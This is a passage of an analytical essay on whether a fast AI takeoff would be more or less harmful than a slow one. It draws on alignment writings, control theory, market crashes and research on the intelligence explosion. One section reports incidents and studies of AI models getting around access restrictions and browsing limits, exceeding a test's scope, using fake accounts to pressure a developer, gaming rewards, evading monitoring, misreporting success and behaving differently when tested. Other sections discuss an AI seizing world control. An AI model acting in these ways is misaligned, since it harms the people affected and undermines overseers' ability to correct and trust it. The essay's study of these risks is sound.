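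This is much closer to thinking fast and acting slowly, but the slowness is a prediction about what people would want, and the design doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. Later in the same essay, he decided that humanity's extrapolated wishes should mostly settle such rules, and that programmers should be wary of building them in. The AI would therefore make an abrupt change if those wishes favoured one.

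### Would a hard takeoff be gentler?

Gopal Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made a bolder claim than Yudkowsky. He pointed out that takeoff speed differs from the speed at which the world changes. He thought the phrase "intelligence explosion" had misled people by making them imagine a nuclear chain reaction, with massive changes that individuals and societies would struggle to handle.

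He then argued that systems far more capable than any human, able to absorb all human knowledge from books, video and current events, would act with matching information, insight and skill. He concluded that if their designers got the values right and the goals stayed stable, a hard takeoff would be "less disruptive" than a soft one. He added that this could apply equally to a collection of AIs.

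Sarma is right to separate the two speeds, but calling a hard takeoff "less disruptive" needs more support than his two-page note gives. More intelligence may well make each action better, but soft and hard takeoffs reach the same level of intelligence in the end. They differ in the period before that. In a soft takeoff, the world might spend years with systems that are capable enough to reorganise an industry but not capable enough to foresee the results. A hard takeoff might get through that stage in an afternoon. On this reading his claim is plausible, because half-competent help can do a lot of damage. But the years of a soft takeoff also let people find faults while the systems are still too weak to do irreparable damage.

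Precision also prevents only accidental harm. The residents of a block of flats have to move when it is demolished, however precisely the crew does the work.

The second half of Sarma's note raises a difficulty for the first. He writes that two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples, but may well quarrel if there is only one. Whether an AI can satisfy everybody therefore depends on its physical resources as well as its values. The week after a hard takeoff, the AI would be vastly more intelligent, but the world would have the same farms, houses and power stations as before. The AI would have to build more of them quickly, make people share or ask them to wait.

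### Five assumptions

The rebuttal works only if all of these are true:

- The AI has the right values at the start.
- Its goals stay stable as it changes itself.
- It can afford to hold back when others are competing with it.
- It knows enough to foresee the side effects of its actions.
- People accept having a machine manage the change for them.

Bad values or unstable goals would make the system misaligned, which is the risk that *p* measures. A failure of restraint, foresight or acceptance could happen even if the system had good values, so it would add to *A*.

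Small mistakes in choosing an AI's values can be fatal. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered telling an AI to maximise happiness and growth. By growth he meant the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. He realised that such an AI would probably have no use for the human race, so he added a third goal, choice.

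Yudkowsky answered that programmers should give the AI a procedure for finding out what people want, rather than a list of values, so that it can correct the programmers' mistakes. That helps with forgotten values, but the procedure itself has to work, and he admitted that getting it to work might be too hard.

A slow system needs good values too, but people have longer to correct it. Sarma makes this point when explaining why the difference between hard and soft takeoff matters in practice. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an SL4 post criticising Yudkowsky's institute, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He thought the public would be frightened by then and would demand regulation. He quoted Goertzel, who agreed that a soft takeoff allows safeguards that a hard one doesn't, but expected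 a "semi-hard" takeoff himself.

**Stable goals.** We have good reason to expect an intelligent system to protect its goals, because it judges any change to itself by the goals it has now. A parent would likewise refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. But the system would protect a mistaken goal for the same reason. Yudkowsky wanted a system whose goals people could still correct as it rewrote itself. Leitl thought no such arrangement could last once the programs began to evolve.

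Today companies mainly change their models by training them further, so the closest evidence is about how training alters behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started gaming its rewards, for example by adding too many caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff monitoring the training noticed the change, went back to an earlier version and altered the training tasks. If an AI went through the same change in an hour, it would probably have to catch the problem itself, using values that had already started to shift.

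Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates unknown severe misalignment across a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" for the models it covers. It also lists some limits of its analysis, including that models' propensities might change suddenly with scale. That possibility matters for a hard takeoff, which would involve a very large change of scale.

### Do current models hold back?

An AI that thinks fast but acts slowly has to stop when continuing would do harm, even if its task gives it a reason to go on. Current models are far from the systems Sarma imagined, and their makers don't claim to have aligned them perfectly. But they are broadly trained to be helpful and avoid harm, so how they behave under pressure is still relevant.

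Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of lapse by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

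IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

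These incidents are minor, but they are relevant because no sinister motive is needed to explain them. When Claude worked around a restriction, it treated the restriction as part of the problem to solve, whereas a system that thinks fast and acts slowly would have to treat it as a reason to stop and ask.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one of these runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according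 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic blamed that summer's incidents on recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and on motivated reasoning. The models had been told at the start that their surroundings were simulated, and when they found evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. This is awkward for Sarma, who expects more capable systems to act on better information. These models had the evidence but may have explained it away because doing so made the task easier.

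A system can cause this kind of harm without having bad goals. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April for its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had found it willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

The defenders' best reply is that recklessness comes from poor training, so better training can remove it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems to get a high score, and none of the publicly available models the company tested went as far. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail.

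Lapses are also fairly rare in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Whether 2% is low depends on how much the system does. If each task carried an independent 2% chance of a severe lapse, the chance of at least one in 100 tasks would be

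1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A faster system gets through its first hundred tasks sooner, and there is less time to catch a lapse before the next one.

Test results are hard to interpret because models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and found that all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 on the UK institute's kind of test, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic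 and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

So current models usually hold back, but neither good values in general nor high ability makes them do so reliably. Whoever builds a fast system would have to train it specifically in restraint and find a better way to check the result than today's tests.

### Holding back when rivals don't

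An aligned AI that moves slowly can be overtaken by its rivals. If it takes a year to introduce a technology gently and a less scrupulous AI introduces the same technology in a week, the world goes through the change in a week.

Yudkowsky saw a related problem in *Creating Friendly AI*. If each new superintelligence ran its own territory, he argued, most might be good, but as more appeared, one would eventually be an aggressor and swallow everyone who lacked a perfect defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. It was one reason he expected a Friendly AI to become the single operating system for the solar system.

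That suggests a reply in favour of the hard takeoff. An AI that got far enough ahead would have no rivals, so it could be patient, whereas a soft takeoff might produce dozens of competing systems that couldn't. But the AI could act slowly only after it had secured its position, and to do that before the others caught up it would have to take control of the world in a hurry, which is a very abrupt change. Sarma's version, which allows for a collection of AIs, avoids the takeover but needs some way for them all to hold back together.

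AI companies already face a mild form of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training and slowed some releases, but "neither is stopping", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) puts it. Anthropic wants a verifiable arrangement for the whole industry to pace itself. It wouldn't need its competitors to agree if good intentions were enough. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how much this competitive pressure matters.

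### Knowing what will happen

Suppose an aligned AI designs a drug that adds twenty healthy years to people's lives. It can easily work out that pension funds would fail if everyone took the drug at once, and it can plan a gradual release. It will have more trouble predicting how people will vote, marry or choose careers once they expect to live to 105. Nobody has ever been in that position, so even Sarma's AI, which has read every book, has no examples to learn from.

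Hibbard made a general version of this point, arguing that using intelligence well takes wisdom, which depends on many fine value judgements that can only come from experience. Humans need decades to mature. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but it might also need far more experience, just as higher animals generally take longer to grow up than lower ones. The analogy is loose because an AI, unlike an animal, can copy what another has learned, though copying doesn't help when no one has had the experience yet.

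A careful AI could deal with its ignorance by testing. It might release the drug in one region, watch what happened and adjust the plan. This is a good answer, but testing would be slow, because people in the trial would take years to rearrange their lives however fast the AI was thinking. An AI that waited for the results would change the world at roughly the pace of a soft takeoff. Acting sooner would mean relying on guesses, and control theory explains precisely why acting faster than feedback returns can do harm.

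### Being managed

Even if everything else goes well, some people will object to a machine deciding how much change they can cope with. Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that he was uneasy about an AI that could coerce individuals because it had calculated that most of humanity would agree. Samantha Atkins, who had earlier argued for preparing as if the singularity would be slow, asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of receiving an alien "gift".

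Yudkowsky told Atkins that the AI would give humanity breathing space to grow up. He replied to Rovner that if programmers wrote a bill of rights into the AI, they would be imposing their own views on everyone. A system that starts from humanity's collective wishes can decide to leave individuals alone, but he thought one that starts from separate individual wishes could never switch to acting on collective ones. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome before launch and approve or reject it. He would also let the programmers stop the project, but not adjust its results to their taste.

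These answers leave out the people who would have to live with the outcome. Only the programmers or the judge can switch the system off, and only until launch. Yudkowsky also guessed that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, so that they would develop their own philosophies. People would then find it hard to tell whether the AI had paused out of consideration for them or had malfunctioned.

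Goertzel saw two strong options for the future. "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator that kept the peace and stopped people from building dangerous technology. "AI Buddha" would grow freely, respect choice where it could, and put the human race in some danger. He tentatively preferred the Buddha. Even with kind motives, an AI that limits the world to a comfortable pace of change and stops others from going faster is worryingly close to Big Brother.

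The best defence of a fast system with good values is that if people value being in charge, an aligned AI will value that too. It would ask them before making major changes and wait for an answer. That would address most of the objection, but parliaments and voters would then set the pace of change, and the AI's speed would mainly help it prepare better proposals.

### Right about aligned systems, wrong about the total

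Even if Sarma is right that a hard takeoff by an aligned system would do less harm than a soft one, a hard takeoff might not be safer overall, because the speed may affect how likely the system is to be aligned. Some invented numbers illustrate this, with harm on a scale where 100% means losing everything.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is aligned | 40% | 60% |
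| Harm if it is aligned | 2% | 10% |
| Harm if it is misaligned | 100% | 100% |
| Expected harm | 60.8% | 46% |

The bottom row comes from the formula used earlier, *p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *A*:

fast: 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 2% = 60.8%

slow: 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%

The slow takeoff is safer overall, even though an aligned system does five times as much harm in it. Making the fast, aligned system perfectly harmless would only reduce the total risk from 60.8% to 60%. Nearly all the danger comes from cases where the system is misaligned, and Sarma's argument doesn't apply to those.

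The answer changes if alignment becomes more reliable. With the other figures unchanged, a fast takeoff is safer if its chance of being aligned is above about 55%. If the chances were 95% for a fast takeoff and 96% for a slow one, the fast takeoff's expected harm would be 6.9%, about half the slow one's 13.6%. Sarma's argument therefore matters most if people have nearly solved alignment and speed hardly affects their chances of success.

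The gap between 40% and 60% is invented, like the other numbers in the table. It represents the extra chances to find and fix mistakes in a slow takeoff, and competition between many projects could shrink or reverse it. The benefit also depends on slowing the takeoff itself rather than delaying its start. Yudkowsky warned that a long wait would in effect build up a hardware overhang and make the takeoff faster, so postponing AI by ten years might lead to the fast takeoff in the table.

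## Can speed cause harm when nobody means harm?

Anders Sandberg, who had argued with Leitl about software progress in 2001, returned to the dangers of speed as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), he considered what happens when computers get much faster and people don't. A controller may be unable to follow a fast system. Parts that each work well may behave badly together or fall out of step. Fast decisions may rest on too little data, and rapid change may use up what he called a "change budget". These problems can all arise without a machine having bad goals, so they could all add to *A*, the harm that a fast transition does when the system is aligned.

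### Steering with old information

One of Sandberg's examples is steering a boat. The rudder takes effect slowly, so an impatient helmsman turns it too far, then too far the other way, and the boat sways from side to side. The simplest equation for this is

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x is how far the boat is off course, x' is how fast that distance is changing, and k is how hard the helmsman corrects. The delay is d, so the helmsman responds to where the boat was d seconds ago.

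To find out when this goes wrong, look for a swing that neither grows nor dies away, x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the boat swings. Putting it into the equation gives

−ω sin(ωt) = −k cos(ωt − ωd)

The two sides are equal at every moment if ω = k and ωd = π/2, since the second condition turns the cosine into a sine. The boundary is therefore at kd = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out when kd is below this value and grow when it is above. At the boundary, the correction arrives a quarter of a swing late, so the helmsman pushes hardest just as the boat is back on course. With a delay of ten seconds, the swings die out at k = 0.1 (kd = 1) but grow at k = 0.2 (kd = 2).

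This equation leaves a slow controller an easy way out, which is to correct more gently. That stops working if the error grows by itself:

x'(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

If k is too small, the error keeps growing, and if it is too large, the correction overshoots. By a standard result in control theory, no value of k works unless ad < 1. Since the error doubles every (ln 2)/a units of time, the controller's information can be at most about 1.44 doubling times old. If it is older, the controller fails, however good its intentions and however much force it can apply. The limit is about six weeks for a problem that doubles every month, and less than an hour and a half for one that doubles every hour.

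A better controller can predict what has happened during the delay, as an experienced helmsman learns to straighten up early. But small errors in the prediction also grow exponentially during that time.

Sandberg makes the same point about empires. The capital will lose a rebellious province if the rebels can dig in before news of the revolt reaches the capital and an army arrives. Empires let local governors act on their own to shorten this delay. But if the provinces speed up and communications don't, the governors also have more reason to break away.

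### Outrunning a stable state

Gentle, steady change can also cause a failure if it is too fast. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. Their simplest example is

x' = (x + L)² − m

where x is the state of the system, L stands for its surroundings and m is a positive constant.

If L stays fixed, x can rest at −L − √m or at −L + √m. Between these points x' is negative, so x falls back to the lower one, which is stable. Above the upper one x' is positive, and x grows without limit. A different fixed value of L moves both points but leaves them the same distance apart, so no fixed value is more dangerous than any other.

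Now let L rise at a steady rate r, and define y = x + L, which measures x relative to its moving surroundings. Then

y' = x' + L' = y² − m + r = y² − (m − r)

If r is less than m, y can settle at −√(m − r), so x follows its stable state and lags behind by a constant amount. If r is greater than m, the right-hand side is always positive, so y never settles and grows without limit.

A square can't be negative, so x can never fall faster than m. Its stable state moves down at speed r, so x can't keep up when r is greater than m. If L then keeps rising long enough, x ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

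How long is long enough depends on the rate. Taking m = 1 and starting from the stable state, the equation gives these limits on how far L can rise before the damage is permanent:

| Rate at which L rises | Largest total rise the system survives |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | no limit |
| 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| instant | 2 |

So a change of less than 2 is harmless however abrupt it is, and a bigger one is harmful only if it happens too fast. The critical rate also depends on the starting point, dropping from 1 to 0.75 if the system is already halfway from y = 0 to the threshold at y = 1.

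Ashwin and colleagues found the same behaviour in a very simple model of the Earth's temperature. They smoothly moved two parameters, which determine how much sunlight the planet reflects, from one set of values to another. The temperature settled again when the speed setting was 0.18 per year but ran away at 0.19, even though the parameters started and ended at the same values in both cases.

A system can be stable at every stage and still fail if it goes through the stages too quickly. So even if people could live happily alongside AI at every level of ability, it wouldn't follow that passing through those levels is safe.

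But the mathematics doesn't show that societies work like this. Nobody has established what x, L and m would be for a country, and Ashwin and colleagues mention economics and social science only as areas where the idea might apply. People can also learn to adapt faster, which would raise m over time. The paper doesn't support a general rule that slower is safer, either. Some systems tip when conditions move slowly through a dangerous range but survive when conditions move through it fast, much as you can pass a finger quickly through a candle flame without burning it.

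### When every part does its job

Automated trading is the best place to look for real cases, because fast programs already trade with one another and the exchanges record what the programs do.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier, even if the extra trading came from people who were also trying to sell.

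Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported in September 2010 that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes and that the orders waiting to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. Their account is included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The end of the fall was far too quick for people to follow. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the SEC in a letter that the price dropped 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds. It fell the last 6 points in 5 milliseconds as stop orders took effect. A stop order automatically sells once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading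 resumed and had nearly recovered by 3:08.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every account's trades to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active of the firms that buy and sell throughout the day, did not change their trading pattern as prices collapsed. The firms acting as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so a seller of 75,000 had to find other buyers, who take time to arrive.

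This is a good example of a system failing even though its parts work. The fund wanted protection, the stop orders limited their owners' losses, and the fast traders traded as they had all week. The pace of selling mattered because buyers couldn't turn up fast enough to match it. But the market was already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when the sale began, so the pace wasn't the only cause.

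The crash also shows how parts of a market can stop moving together. Some individual shares kept falling while the futures were recovering. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several of them, but according to CME Group, orders went to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers and were not fully coordinated with the exchange. More than two minutes after futures trading had resumed, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the regulators' finding that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

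The trading venues could undo much of this by cancelling the most absurd trades. This is a great advantage of a stock market over a power grid or a hospital, where nobody can reverse the events of the last twenty minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, began using new software to send orders to exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted its trades and stopped once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

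The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Acting on bad information, the technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers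 to run the old function too.

The original mistake had nothing to do with speed. A second person checking the installation could have caught it. But the damage from a mistake like this is roughly

harm = harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight lost about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Still, the 2010 crash is stronger evidence for the speed argument, because most of the software involved was doing what its owners wanted, and Knight's was not.

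### Events too short for people

Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price crashes and spikes too short for any human to take part in, lasting less than a second and a half. Their *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of a study they published in 2013, uses prices recorded to the millisecond on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011. The market's behaviour changed abruptly below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, where extreme events became frequent. They interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

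In their explanation, as Sandberg summarises it, traders outnumber strategies and have too little time to process information, so many programs do the same thing at once and the price jumps.

Later work gives speed a smaller role. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events in the US stock market across different years and found that liquidity, the supply of people and programs ready to trade, played a dominant part in causing them. A single order can move the price a long way when few others are waiting. On this view, low liquidity causes much of the damage, and the speed of trading makes it extremely difficult for anyone to step in.

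### What circuit breakers fixed, and what they missed

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses trading when something looks wrong. The one that stopped the fall in E-minis worked well. It paused trading for five seconds, a thousand times as long as the final 6-point drop took. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders but no trades went through, so new buyers could arrive while the price stood still.

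SEC chairman Mary Schapiro announced in September 2010 that many individual shares now also had circuit breakers, which paused trading if the price moved 10% within five minutes. According to the fund industry body ICI, the SEC also banned "stub quotes", which are placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at, and clarified which mistaken trades the exchanges would cancel.

These rules closed some of the gaps the crash had exposed, but a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures. The half-second fall in E-minis was just over 1%, so it would not have triggered a 10% rule. The futures exchange caught it because its limit was much tighter, at 6 points. A drawback of tight rules is that odd trades could trigger needless halts, as Schapiro warned in InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. She favoured a system that would block trades outside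 a set range and let others continue.

Breakers can also stop one market at its limit while another falls further. On the morning of 24 August 2015, E-minis fell by their 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. The largest fund tracking the same index opened at 9:30 down 5.2%, according to an SEC report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Knight's problem was different, because price rules apply whether or not a firm meant to place its orders.

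Sandberg thinks a circuit breaker needs a trigger that is present when, and only when, there is a real problem. Without one, it will stop the events its designers described but may let everything else through, creating a false sense of security. Yudkowsky's mechanism for counting unapproved improvements has the same weakness.

Circuit breakers also depend on stopping being safe. Trading in a share can stop for five minutes without much harm. But if people had come to rely on an AI for medicine and electricity, pausing it could be as dangerous as letting it continue.

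### Too little data, too much change

Faster computers can make decisions sooner without getting evidence any sooner. Sandberg gives an example from October 2013, when oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years before. Checking the message would have taken longer than trading on it. Once prices were rising, even a trader who knew the tweet was about the past war had reason to buy as others did.

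This problem comes from competition that rewards whoever acts first. Speed of thought alone doesn't cause it, because a system could avoid it by waiting.

The change budget is Sandberg's most speculative idea. He argues that a person, organisation or piece of software can absorb a certain amount of change and remain itself, but that the same change made instantly may destroy what people valued about it. A hospital that replaces all its nurses over ten years is still the same hospital in most ways that matter, but if it replaces them overnight, it loses what the former nurses knew about the place and one another.

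He doesn't say how to measure the budget or how it refills, and the argument works only if it does refill. If the budget were fixed, going slowly would only delay the day it ran out. Suppose a community can absorb 10 units of change at once and recovers 1 unit of capacity a year. Change of 3 units a year would exhaust the budget in five years, while change of 1 unit a year never would. Small changes would then be safe at any speed and large ones only if they were slow, as in the tipping example. These numbers are invented, and we have no good way to find the real ones.

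### Only relative speed counts

The best reply to this is in Sandberg's own paper. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice, and if a controller speeds up as much as the thing it controls, "then nothing changes".

Speeding everything up by the same factor does not make control harder in either example. A self-growing error is controllable only if ad < 1, where a is the error's growth rate and d is the controller's delay. If the error grows a thousand times as fast and the controller responds a thousand times as fast, a is multiplied by 1,000 and d is divided by 1,000, so ad stays the same. In the tipping example, speeding up the whole system multiplies r and m by the same number, so the system still copes if r was less than m before.

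Faster controllers can even make dangerous things safer. An airbag's control unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, long before the driver could react. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Sandberg calls this kind of improvement a "cybernetic feedback shift", in which control becomes fast enough to stabilize a system that used to swing out of control.

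An automatic cut-off could have stopped Knight Capital's unwanted orders without slowing its trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a cut-off at the account's existing $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second.

The writer Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *The Dangers of Machine Intelligence*, expects society to adopt a general version of this. He thinks the real danger is many simple, understandable programs interacting too fast for anyone to check. He proposes a speed limit for ordinary programs and faster "cop" programs to police them.

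A fast, well-meaning controller can make a fast system stable if it measures the right things and can act on what it finds. This is a strong objection to the claim that speed must cause harm. But somebody must build the controller correctly before the fast system arrives. The controller is also another fast program, and the 2010 crash shows that programs that behave well on their own can do damage when they interact.

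### The parts that still run at human speed

A controller's delay includes the time it takes to gather information, think, act and wait for the action to take effect. Suppose a system monitoring a new technology needs 3 days to analyse each set of results, and the effects of its decisions take 27 days to show. Making the analysis instant would cut the delay only from 30 days to 27. By the rule ad < 1, the system could then control problems that double every 19 days, which is only slightly better than every 21.

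Some of these delays are physical. Sandberg points out that signals already travel at close to the speed of light, and that large machinery responds slowly however fast its controller runs. Other delays come from people, who need time to learn a trade, recover from an illness or decide whether they trust a stranger. A faster AI might shorten some of these human delays, for instance with better teaching, but getting people to do such things a thousand times faster would mean changing what people are.

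When the tipping example is applied to people, r is the speed at which their surroundings change and m is the fastest they can adapt. A faster controller can do little to raise m, so it has to keep r low. The reply about relative speed therefore removes the danger to machines that depend only on other machines, but people still need change to be slowed, and the AI has to do this instead of them.

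The AI would also have to know how fast people could adapt. Sandberg distinguishes the speed gap between a system and its controller from the speed gap between a system and the human world whose goals it is supposed to serve. Faster controllers can close only the first gap. In any conversation the slowest participant sets the pace, so fast systems have an incentive to deal mainly with one another and consult people as little as possible.

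The same thing limits how quickly anyone can find mistakes. A fast program gets through years of work in a day, so its internal faults show up quickly, but its harmful effects on people can still take years to appear, as they would with the life-extending drug.

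## Can human oversight and institutions keep pace?

Parliaments, courts, scientific journals and safety inspectors work only as fast as people can read, argue and decide. If AI made the world change much faster than that, people would have to rush their decisions or hand them to machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, describes what this might be like even if the machines were aligned.

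### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that timeline, an aircraft makes the first nonstop Pacific crossing in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had only twenty-four hours.

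If people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same history would happen sooner. Because they wouldn't, the paper describes a second version, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the next century's progress will probably fit into a decade, and they argue mostly from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on and each system needs only a tenth as much. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

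They estimate that a century of progress in ten years would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. This allows for the easy discoveries running out and for researchers duplicating one another's work. Laboratories and experiments might also hold things up, so they raise the requirement to 10,000 times. Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing fivefold a year, which over ten years gives

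5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million

That is nearly a thousand times more than they need. Growth of about 2.5 times a year would be enough, since 2.5¹⁰ is roughly 10,000. So their conclusion could hold despite a large error in the growth rate.

The weaker part of the argument is the step from faster research to faster change in everyday life. To the objection that drug trials and particle accelerators can't go much faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average. Medicine could stand still, and enough progress in mathematics and computer science would still bring the total to a century's worth. But a hundred years of new theorems can leave people's lives largely undisturbed. The world around them won't change that fast unless somebody builds things. The paper's answer is an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, and output doubles every few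 years or even months.

### What aligned AI would come too late for

The paper mainly warns about "grand challenges", its term for developments that could make the whole future much better or worse depending on how they are handled. New bioweapons might arrive in the same few years as drone armies that obey one ruler without question. Governments would also have to decide whether some AI systems deserve legal rights and who may claim resources in space. In the past, they might have had decades to deal with each of these.

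One reply is that an aligned superintelligence could deal with all these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that an AI will soon find much faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology for later. But some problems would arise before superintelligence exists. For example, a general might seize a country using AI that can run an army but is well short of superintelligence, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.

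Other solutions are available only early on. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and taking everything, and its rival offers it a guaranteed 20% share instead. The expected share is the same, but most countries would prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune matters more than the last. If we measure value by the square root of the share, the comparison is

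guaranteed share: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

gamble: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

After winning, the same country would get a value of 1 by keeping everything and only √0.8 ≈ 0.89 by giving the loser a fifth, so it would no longer want the deal. The two sides have to negotiate while neither knows who will win, and a faster takeoff gives them less time.

Some preparations also take a long time even with good advice. Politicians serve for years at a time, treaties take years to negotiate, and a minister who knows nothing about AI can't learn the subject in the week it becomes urgent.

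MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would bring distinctive problems because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, though they explicitly do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. Some of the problems they describe lie outside the speed argument. An AI that helps a general take over a country is not aligned with the people who live there, so this danger belongs to *M*, the harm from misaligned systems. Hasty treaties and badly thought-out laws belong to *A*, because people could make those mistakes even with honest and well-meaning AI advisers, for example by not listening to them. The paper points out that officials already choose advisers partly for their loyalty.

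### Does the rate of change hurt people?

The worry is older than AI. In a 1955 essay about nuclear weapons and control of the climate, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "the crisis is due to the rapidity of progress" and asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his answer that there is no cure for progress and that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. He was moderately hopeful because humanity had come through similar tests before.

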